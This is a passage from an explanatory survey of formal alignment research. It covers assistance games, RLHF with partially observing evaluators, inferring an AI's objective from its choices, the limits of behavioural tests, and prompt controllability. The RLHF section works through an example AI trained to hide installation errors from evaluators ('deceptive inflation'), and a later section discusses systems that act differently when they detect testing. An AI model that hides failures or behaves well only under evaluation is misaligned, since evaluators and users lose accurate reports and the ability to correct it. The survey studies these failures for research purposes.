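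In the flight example, the airline cancels the $370 flight one day in five, and only the assistant can see the airline's record. If the traveller hears nothing about a cancellation, what she should believe depends on the assistant's policy:

| What the assistant does about cancellations | Chance that the flight is cancelled if she hears nothing |
|---|---|
| Always reports them | 0 |
| Reports half of them | 0.11 |
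| Never reports them | 0.20 |
| Unknown, but 80% of assistants always report them and 20% never do | 0.05 |

The value in the second row is 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8). In the last row, she doesn't know the policy but has a calibrated prior over it, which is also enough. If the AI's policy changes between games, she needs to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes.

These conditions are very hard for a real user to meet. The policy of a large neural network covers every conversation it might have, and not even its developer can predict all of its responses. The user of a commercial assistant also doesn't know how the next update will change it. A calibrated prior requires less, but she would still have to know how common each kind of assistant is, which she has few ways to find out. The calculation is also enormous, because the method in the proof tracks every possible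 history of states and AI observations. With ten states, ten possible observations and three AI actions, there are 300 billion combinations after five rounds.

The result shows that errors come from mistaken beliefs about what the assistant reports. If the assistant never reports cancellations and the traveller knows this, she is uncertain but not misled. She is misled if she thinks it always reports them, because she then treats a 20% risk of cancellation as zero. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues call withholding information "interference" rather than "deception".

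### Why a helpful AI might withhold information

One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, for example by discarding details or adding random errors. An AI's action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the state and the reward but give the person a strictly more informative signal. Hiding a cancellation notice from a traveller is interference, because she could ignore the notice if she saw it but can't reconstruct it if she doesn't.

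An AI with no private information never needs to interfere with what a person sees if she acts optimally, because it can always show her more and she can ignore whatever she doesn't need. Suppose an AI installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal AI turns logging on and lets her see its failures.

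Emmons and colleagues identify three situations in which an AI that fully shares the person's goals should interfere anyway.

#### Passing on what it knows

A user wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA. She can see which versions are available, and the AI can see which ones are compatible with her other software. The AI can't send her messages, but it can remove versions from her list. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, picking at random from the full list works 25% of the time, while picking from the filtered list always works.

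Once we consider the AI's whole policy, this is consistent with the classic theorem that a single decision maker never does worse, on average, with more information. If she knows that the AI removes incompatible versions, she can learn about compatibility from the shorter list but not from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference of this second kind.

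If the AI can send the person messages, it no longer needs to interfere with individual observations. But the proof assumes that she understands the messages and that reading them takes no time or effort, so in practice a filtered list may still be better than a long explanation.

#### Finding out what she wants

A user picks one of two computers for a job, and later the AI will pick one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the processor's brand. The right choice is worth 1 now and 10 later. Both computers available now are CPU-optimised, so if she picks the one she likes better, the AI learns only which brand she prefers. If the AI initially thought she was equally likely to prefer GPUs or CPUs, its later choice will be right half the time, for an average total of 1 + 5 = 6.

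The AI can do better by making one of the computers look GPU-optimised. Her choice then shows which type she prefers. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the AI always makes the right choice later, so the total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

This interference is more troubling than a filtered list, because the AI shows the person something false. She could make the interference unnecessary by using a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers GPUs, but people are unlikely to give up what they want now to follow a code that nobody has explained to them. Letting the AI send her messages doesn't remove the need to interfere, because she has the information, but letting both of them send messages does. A direct question would bring the total to 11 minus the burden of answering, so the AI should ask if that burden is less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues have in mind cases with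 so many decisions that asking each time would be cumbersome.

#### Sparing her a hard choice

A user has to choose between two options for a terminal command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which option is better. With the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, her average utility is

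- with the manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) = 3.862
- with the summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 3.928

The summary works better because it hides the cases in which little is at stake. A reader of the manual who learns that the better option is worth only 1 picks the wrong one 27% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a reader of the summary.

This reason to withhold information applies to fairly consistent people, not very inconsistent ones. With β = 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Someone who makes many mistakes benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that full information is always at least as good when β is small enough. When β is large enough, full information is worse if it adds only how much better the best option is.

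Messages wouldn't help here, because neither party has private information. The result depends heavily on the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that people choose carelessly when the options are close in value. All of the extra mistakes come from that assumption. The length of the manual doesn't appear in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that people are more likely to misread a long one. Someone who followed the manual's advice would do as well with either text.

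### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which withholding information has both a drawback and a benefit. Each of five products is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the AI sees the second number for some of them. The AI hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the numbers she sees. The AI's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

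They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the AI could see two of the second numbers and the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), hiding four of the five products worked best, which amounts to choosing for her. With more consistent people, the AI did better to hide fewer. The average values at the two extremes can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Person picks at random | Person always picks the highest number she sees |
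|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

How many products the AI should hide also depends on what it knows. In the simulations, when the AI saw none of the second numbers, each product it hid made the result worse. The more of those numbers it saw, the more products were worth hiding. For a person who always picks the highest number she sees, an AI that knows all five second numbers should hide two or three products, which brings the average to 1.417.

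The experiment had no human participants, and the simulated person did not consider why products were missing. The experiment also gave the AI no other way to share what it knew. If an AI that saw the second number for each of the five products could report those numbers, a person who added each one to her own number for that product and always picked the highest total would find the best product every time, so hiding products would not help her.

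### Training on what evaluators see

In the models so far, the AI and the person have had the same true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, developers have to estimate the person's reward. Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, the developers fit a reward function to the evaluators' choices, and the AI learns to maximise that function. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when evaluators see only part of what the AI did but the training method assumes that they saw everything.

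Let G(h) be the true value to her of a sequence of events h, and o(h) what she sees of it. She forms a belief B about what happened and judges the sequence by its average value under that belief:

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | o(h)) G(h′)

The sum runs over all sequences h′. She compares sequences by the Boltzmann rule, using G_obs in place of G. If what she sees is fully determined by what happened, an AI trained on unlimited comparisons learns to maximise G_obs, which is how good things look to her.

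The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse. One of the two is always zero. Averaging over everything a policy might lead to gives

how good the policy looks = how good it is + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Suppose training replaces the truly best policy with one that looks better but is worse. The new policy must then have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two possible failures:

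- **Deceptive inflation** is a policy that looks better than the best policy and has a higher average overestimation error.
- **Overjustification** is a policy that is worse than the best policy and has a lower average underestimation error. The AI pays too much to show that it is doing well.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is.

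#### Hiding an error

An AI has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, which succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a failure that the AI hides is worth −6. Stopping without trying is worth 0. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. An evaluator who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so the expected value to her is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

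| What the AI does | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Stops | 0 | −3 |

RLHF therefore teaches the AI to hide errors. This behavior is called deceptive inflation, and here its average overestimation error is 1.5. The evaluator could prevent it only if she were more than 5/6 sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure, because only then would she rate a missing message below an open error.

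An evaluator who is too suspicious causes problems when the installation is unlikely to work. If the chance of success is 10%, the AI should stop. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she rates stopping very poorly, and RLHF trains the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log the error.

#### Proving a success

In a second example, the AI has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The installation again succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. By default, the log shows only failures. The AI can also produce a detailed log that proves a success, but the user would rather not see it, which lowers the value of a success to 4. An evaluator who sees no message thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI has installed NumPy, so she values silence at 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

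| What the AI does | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 |

RLHF chooses the detailed log, which is overjustification. The underestimation error falls from 2.25 to 0, but the user loses 0.5.

A more trusting evaluator makes the result worse. If she thinks silence means success 90% of the time, she values silence at 4.5, and RLHF teaches the AI to do nothing and still get credit for success. No level of trust leads RLHF to the default log, because a silent success looks the same to her as stopping, and stopping never produces a visible failure.

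Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples over a range of beliefs and penalties. The agents switched behaviour where the theory predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example. Similar failures have occurred with real evaluators. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand for merely being in front of the ball. The paper also cites work by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled evaluators who had limited time or expertise.

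An evaluator who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would prevent both failures. Her estimates would be right on average, even if she saw nothing. Like calibrated beliefs, this requires far more knowledge than a real evaluator could have.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what the evaluator believed had happened, they could apply her feedback to those events. If she praises the robot hand because she thinks it has grasped the ball, the AI should learn that grasping is good.

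Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four versions of the installation examples. A learner that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the successes to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine the evaluator's values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two settings are equally likely, her feedback fits the true values, which are 10 for a success with open logging and 10 for a success with errors hidden, but it fits values of −10 and 30 equally well. An AI that learned the second pair would hide errors.

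These models assume that the evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré propose that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains an error. Let λ(h) list how strongly each feature is present in h, ε(o) list how strongly the evaluator believes each is present when she sees o, and R list how much she values each one. Then

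true value of h = λ(h) · R

her rating of o = ε(o) · R

The dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding the results. If developers know λ and ε, they can work out R from her ratings and use it to value what actually happened.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Her rating |
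|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 contain only non-linear storytelling, with value n, and moral lessons, with value m. Their ratings give n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. Stories 1 and 3 then show that rule-breaking is worth −2 to her and scariness is worth 1. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any other story with known features.

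#### When ambiguity remains

Ratings leave an ambiguity if some change to R would keep every rating the same but alter the true value of something the AI could do. Suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of code, and one contains a security vulnerability that she doesn't notice. The strength of "vulnerability" is zero in all her beliefs, so her ratings are consistent with any value R gives to vulnerabilities, and the AI might learn that they are good. Adding one piece of code in which she notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though she still misjudges the piece whose vulnerability she missed. Her feedback can therefore reveal her values despite her mistakes, if developers know which mistakes she makes.

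Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if, for everything the AI could do, λ(h) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o) that the evaluator forms about what she is shown. Prior knowledge about her values can make up for missing data. If we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons equally strongly, we don't need Alice's rating of story 3.

Developers won't know an evaluator's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that developers can instead use a broader model, as long as it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, it recovers the same true values. But it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model, so developers may need more ratings. Lang and Forré suggest building the broader model from the internal features of a large AI model, because interpretability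 researchers have had some success translating these features into concepts that people understand.

That part of the proposal is untested. The basic theory assumes that evaluators can give exact numerical ratings and that each of an evaluator's features has a definite strength in everything the AI might do. The second assumption is reasonable for scariness in a story, but for a concept like the happiness of ghosts, the developers would have to choose a value for λ themselves, and the pointers problem would remain.

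## What a person can infer about the AI's own objective

An AI trained on the ratings of a misinformed evaluator optimises for how good things look to her rather than how good they are, so it no longer shares her reward. If she wants to know what its objective is, she has to infer it from its outputs. Several objectives can fit the same behaviour, which is also the AI's difficulty when it infers her preferences.

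### Alignment and compliance

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI that makes choices on a person's behalf. In this Luce Alignment Model, each option x has a positive value u(x) to the person and v(x) to the AI. Write u(S) and v(S) for the total values of all the options on a menu S. The AI then picks x with probability

P(x | S) = α u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) v(x)/v(S)

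Each fraction is a Luce rule, which is the Boltzmann rule written with u(x) = exp(βU(x)). The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's compliance, meaning how often it follows her utility instead of its own. Alignment is how close v is to u, ignoring scale, because doubling every value leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A perfectly compliant AI and a perfectly aligned AI both choose exactly as the person would, but they carry different risks because a misaligned AI's choices change if its compliance α falls. With u = (3, 1), the person picks the first of two options 75% of the time. A perfectly aligned AI does the same at any α. An AI with the opposite values, v = (1, 3), picks the first option 75% of the time at α = 1, 65% at α = 0.8, and 25% at α = 0.

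Choices from a single menu can't separate the two quantities. With u = (3, 1) again, these two AIs behave identically:

| Compliance α | AI's own values v | Probability of the first option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.625 |
| 0.25 | (7, 5) | 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.583 = 0.625 |

The first AI follows her half the time and otherwise picks at random. The second follows her less often, but its own values rank the options the same way hers do. Both produce the same 62.5% rate, so watching more choices from this menu would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't help her tell the two AIs apart.

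### Changing the menu

Suleymanov separates alignment from compliance by comparing choices across menus. Under a single Luce rule, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same regardless of what else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A mixture of two different Luce rules violates this property.

Suppose the first AI in the table is choosing between flights A and B. A third flight, C, is worth 4 to the traveller and 6 to the AI, perhaps because the airline pays the AI's developer. Now u = (3, 1, 4), v = (1, 1, 6) and α = 0.5.

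| Menu | Her own choices | The AI's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 75%, 25% | 62.5%, 37.5% |
| A, B, C | 37.5%, 12.5%, 50% | 25%, 12.5%, 62.5% |

Her odds of choosing A over B are 3:1 on both menus. The AI's odds rise from 5:3 on the first menu to 2:1 on the second. On the second menu, the AI mostly picks C when it follows its own values, so a larger share of its choices of A or B comes from following hers.

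An observer who has both sets of choices can try out values of α by subtracting α times her probabilities from the AI's. With α = 0.5, the remainder favours A and B equally on both menus, as a fixed v requires. With α = 0.25, the remainder favours A over B by 7 to 5 on the first menu and 5 to 3 on the second, which no fixed v can produce. Suleymanov also derives α directly. Let P be the AI's probabilities, H the person's, and S and T two menus that both contain A and B. Then

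α = [P(A|S) P(B|T) − P(B|S) P(A|T)] / [P(A|S) H(B|T) + H(A|S) P(B|T) − P(B|S) H(A|T) − H(B|S) P(A|T)]

Here α is 0.015625 / 0.03125 = 0.5. If any other pair of options whose odds shift gives a different value, the model is wrong. If the AI's choices differ from hers but its odds never shift, α is 0. If the AI's choices match hers on every menu, nothing can distinguish full compliance from full alignment.

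The method needs a lot of data. In the flight example, the AI picks A in 62.5% of its choices between A and B on the short menu and 66.7% on the long one. The observer would need about 1,900 choices from each menu for that difference to be twice its standard error. An AI can easily answer that many queries, but a person can't, and Suleymanov suggests generating the human data synthetically.

#### Without the person's choices

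Suleymanov also considers an observer who sees only the AI's choices, as when someone has fully delegated a task. With at least four options, the observer can almost always recover the two sets of values but can't tell which set is whose, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every probability the same.

In the paper's example, u = (1, 2, 4, 5), v = (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and α = 0.75. The observer fixes the first option's value at 1, solves a cubic equation for the second option's value and gets 2, 0.8 and a spurious 1.34. The pair (2, 0.8) implies that α is 0.75 or 0.25, the pair (2, 1.34) implies 0.41 or 0.59, and the third pair implies an impossible negative weight. Repeating this for the other options leaves only 0.75 and 0.25. The observer learns that the two objectives are nearly opposite, but not whether the AI mostly follows the person or mostly ignores her. The person could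 settle this by recognising her own values.

In the model, every departure from u comes from the AI's own objective. But an assistant that shares her reward and mistakes her for another kind of traveller a quarter of the time would make the same choices as one with α = 0.75 and that traveller's tastes. So she can't tell from these data whether the AI has a different goal or has misunderstood hers.

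### Objectives fitted to language models

Suleymanov's paper is purely theoretical. The closest application to real models comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, who inferred how GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout weigh different kinds of medical error. Each model read a patient's details and could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate query, it gave its probability p that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three actions are

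- diagnosing: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling out: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: a fixed cost

The researchers then found the losses that best explained the decisions under the Boltzmann rule. Leaving deferral aside, a model that switches from ruling out to diagnosing at p = 0.2 treats a missed illness as 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. This inference requires the stated probabilities, because the same switch at p = 0.5 would mean that the model treats the two errors as equally bad.

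The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with the fitted costs. All of the models struggled to describe their own trade-offs accurately, so asking a model about its objective is a poor substitute for studying its choices. They also struggled to adopt different trade-offs when asked. This resembles low compliance, although a model might also fail because it can't turn a list of costs into decisions. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Suleymanov's comparison of two sets of choices. It fits the same decision model to people's choices and to language models' choices, then compares the weights.

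A fixed v may be a poor description of a language model. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that a minor change in a prompt's format often changed which option a model preferred, in all four models they tested. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment that made 25,920 queries about 28 pairs of gambles to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to pick the safer gamble when asked to choose, but to put the higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. A model with this pattern might advise a business to call a sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job before one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job, yet set a higher selling price on the second lead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version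 and the subject. If v changes with the wording, the odds between two options can shift for reasons unrelated to compliance, and the formula for α will give a meaningless number.

### What tests cannot rule out

An AI's behaviour might also depend on whether someone is testing it. Suleymanov proposes comparing α in the laboratory with α in real use to detect this, but that requires data from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests alone can establish. The central theorem makes three assumptions:

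1. The tests cover a finite set of situations, and the evaluator sees only behaviour.
2. The system might have an objective that makes its behaviour depend on signs that it is being tested.
3. At least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can then distinguish those two objectives. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the system's replies. Every factor is the same under both objectives, so the record is equally probable under both, and by Bayes' rule the odds between them do not change.

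Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is reliable with probability 0.8, careless with probability 0.1, and reliable only under test with probability 0.1. A careless system fails each test with probability 0.1, and the other two kinds never fail. After 50 passes, the probability that the system is careless falls to 0.0006. The probability that it is reliable only under test rises slightly, to 0.11, and stays there however many more tests the system passes.

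The theorem depends mainly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and does not claim that well-behaved systems are deceptive or that tests are useless. The theorem's practical importance depends on how plausible such objectives are. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites recent evidence that awareness of evaluation can inflate safety scores.

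#### Limiting the possible objectives

The theorem assumes that the class of possible systems includes ones that act differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro accepts, for example, that tests could in principle identify the objective of a system too simple to represent its context. The theorem also doesn't apply to the Luce Alignment Model, because that model assumes the same v and α for every menu. Such a restriction would need independent support for large language models. Santos-Grueiro argues that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough, because ordinary training can produce behaviour that depends on the context.

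#### Looking inside

Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, so an evaluator who records internal activations as well as outputs may be able to tell the two systems apart. Santos-Grueiro considers this the most natural way forward but doesn't claim that current interpretability tools are reliable enough. One difficulty is that a network can carry information without using it, as the experiments on Gemma's beliefs about travellers showed.

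Full access to an AI system doesn't guarantee that a person can determine its objective. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that checking whether a system has a given alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, and impossible in general for systems that can run any program. These are worst-case results, and Großmann notes that they don't rule out verifying restricted systems.

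#### Settling for estimates

Tests can also support a more modest conclusion about how often a system fails, rather than what its objective is. If the tests are a random sample of real use and the system can't distinguish them from real use, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is being tested, which is 0 if its observations give no clue and about 0.69 if they always give it away. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between the two settings by at most

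√(2I)

More realistic tests therefore make the results more trustworthy, but even a weak clue matters. With I = 0.005, the limit is 10%, so a system that never fails a test could still fail that often in real use. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires a value of I below 0.0000005.

### Gaining from AIs with other objectives

A person may not need to know what any one AI is aiming for if she can consult several whose objectives differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. She has some private information about it, and several AIs share some other information. Their game runs as follows:

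1. Each AI's provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how the AI will reply to anything she might write.
2. She sees all the rules and plans how to question the AIs and act on their answers.
3. She and the AIs receive their information about the state.
4. She talks to each AI privately for a fixed number of rounds.
5. She acts, and everyone's utility depends on her action and the state.

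The AIs may each want something quite different from what she wants. The main condition is that some weighted average of their utilities Uᵢ comes close to her utility u, for every action a and state y:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. She doesn't have to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and half of patients do better on each. The better drug is worth 0.6 to a patient and the other 0.4. Only the AIs can tell which drug is better for a patient. Each AI's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and minus 0.3 if she prescribes the rival's. The 0.3s cancel, so the average of the AIs' utilities equals the patient's benefit, and ε = 0.

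| What the doctor prescribes | Patient's benefit | Company A's AI | Company B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The better drug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If company A had the only AI, it would gain by having the doctor keep prescribing drug A. With two AIs, company B can raise its utility from 0.2 to 0.6 by deploying an AI that always names the better drug. Whenever patients get less than 0.6 on average, the AIs' average utility is also below 0.6, so at least one company would gain by switching to honest advice. Patients therefore get the better drug in every equilibrium.

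In general, the user's utility in any equilibrium is at least

utility with a perfectly aligned AI − 2ε

The average of the AIs' utilities can differ from the person's by ε before a switch and by ε after it, so ε counts twice. The proof requires that switching to honest advice have the same result whichever AI switches. This holds if a perfectly aligned AI could tell her enough to find her best action. It also holds without that assumption if she tries out all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

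A third version covers a user who makes mistakes. She honestly reports her current estimates in each round, then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. This version assumes that her information and the AIs' overlap, so each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is weaker by a further ln(number of actions)/β, plus an error that shrinks extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three actions and ε = 0, the bound rules out total failure only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ rounds, though real conversations could do far better than this worst case.

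#### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AIs match a person more closely than any single AI does. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini with one prompt played the user, and the same model with 100 rephrased prompts played the AIs. The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single AI. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71%. A simple average of the AIs' film ratings did worse than the best single AI, so the weights matter. With real survey answers and nine language models, weighted mixtures also matched individual respondents more closely than any one model did.

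This supports the idea behind the condition, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the experiments measured average error. A mixture that is exactly right about 99 of 100 outcomes and off by 0.5 on the other has a mean squared error of only 0.0025. Even with the best constant c, its ε is 0.25, and the guarantee is weaker by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

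The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six AIs, in which the user picks one AI and receives a single message. Her utility never fell below the guarantee and sometimes matched it. In most cases, adding a second AI helped her considerably. The AIs in these games were tables of utilities, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how companies or chatbots would behave.

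#### When competition falls short

Competition cancels out biases only if they point in different directions. If both drug companies also valued any prescription 0.3 more than advice to exercise, equal weights would leave ε = 0.15, and patients could lose up to 0.3. Collina and colleagues show that independent errors average out if each AI's utility matches the user's on average, but this can take many AIs. With three actions and ten states, their formula requires 355 AIs for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. Today's developers use similar data and methods, so their AIs' errors are probably not independent.

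The model also assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user understands every AI's conversation rule. The second assumption is as unrealistic here as it is for a person forming calibrated beliefs about what an AI withholds. In the version where the user tries out the AIs first, her choice would be undermined if an AI behaved differently during the trial, but the model rules this out by letting her see the full rule in advance. Collina and colleagues add that commitment suits models with fixed weights better than agents that change over time, and that they consider only one kind of user. They also cite work by Fudenberg and Liang on how much to reveal to a single AI that may be misaligned.

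## Which outputs a person can reach through repeated prompts

A person who can't determine an AI's objective may still be able to get what she wants from it by looking at each output and adjusting her next prompt. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and power grids, she is a controller who sends inputs to a system and measures its outputs. In an assistance game, she controls the outcome by changing the AI's belief about her goal. The models in this section specify only which outputs follow which inputs, and don't require the AI to have a belief about her goal.

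The first control theories of prompting, from 2023, were about producing exact texts. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), researchers called a language model controllable on a dataset if prompts of at most k tokens (words or parts of words) could produce all but a small share ε of the desired texts. They also derived a limit, which loosens in proportion to k, on what self-attention, a central component of these models, can be made to output. Newer work covers whole dialogues and measures a property of the output, such as its formality, instead of requiring an exact text.

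### Dialogue as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, describe a dialogue with a text or image model as follows:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State xₜ | the starting text x₀, then the model's latest output | a greeting, then a very short story |
| Input uₜ | what the user sends | a request for a story that is 25% formal |
| Dynamics φ | the rule that produces the next output | the language model |
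| Readout h | a measurement of the output, yₜ = h(xₜ) | a formality score from 0 to 1 |

The next output is

xₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ, …, x₀; uₜ, …, u₀)

The state in this model is only the latest text. Unlike the state of a Markov decision process, it leaves out information that affects what happens next, so φ must take the whole history as input.

The reachable set contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting text after t turns:

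R(x₀, t) = { y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ gives yₜ = y }

The controllable set contains the measurements that are reachable from every starting text. Since a single starting text could make this set empty, Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which contains the measurements reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts. Suppose there are four starting texts, and a user can get a sentence of 2, 3, 5 or 8 words from three of them but not from the fourth. Those lengths are in the 0.25-controllable set but not in the controllable set.

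A user may be able to reach an output even if the model doesn't follow requests faithfully. Suppose a model writes formally when asked for informal text, and informally when asked for formal text. A user who discovers the swap can get either style and has full control, but one who asks for the style she wants gets the opposite. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately, by comparing what the user requested with what the model produced. They call this measure calibration.

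### Estimating what is reachable

Nobody can work out the reachable set of a large model from its equations, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first divide the range of measurements into N bins. With a tolerance of γ = 0.1, formality scores from 0 to 1 fall into 10 bins. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw k starting prompts at random.
2. From each one, run m dialogues with randomly drawn inputs and record the measurement at the end of each.
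3. Take the measurements found from each starting prompt, give or take γ, as its estimated reachable set.
4. Keep only what appears in all k sets. This is the estimated controllable set.

The number of dialogues per starting prompt depends on p, the smallest probability that counts. If random inputs land in a bin with probability p, all m dialogues miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping that chance below δ_R requires

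m ≥ ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N.

The number of starting prompts depends on α. A bin that is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of them survives all k comparisons with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. To keep the amount of wrongly included output below ε, except with probability δ_C, the algorithm needs

k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

The overall confidence is then at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

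Take 10 bins, p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and a target confidence of 0.9. With δ_C = 0.05, k is ln(0.0025)/ln(0.9), which rounds up to 57 starting prompts. It might seem enough to have 95% confidence in the reachable set of each one, but all 57 estimates have to be right at once:

| Error allowed per starting prompt, δ_R | Dialogues per starting prompt | Total dialogues | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
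| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 135 | 7,695 | 0.54 |
| 0.0009 | 182 | 10,374 | 0.90 |

The stricter standard requires relatively few extra dialogues, because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ_R. Making the error per prompt more than 50 times smaller takes 75% more dialogues. The bound is also conservative. When Cheng and colleagues ran the procedure 200 times on one starting prompt, about 40 dialogues were enough for 95% confidence, compared with 104 under the formula.

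#### What "unreachable" means

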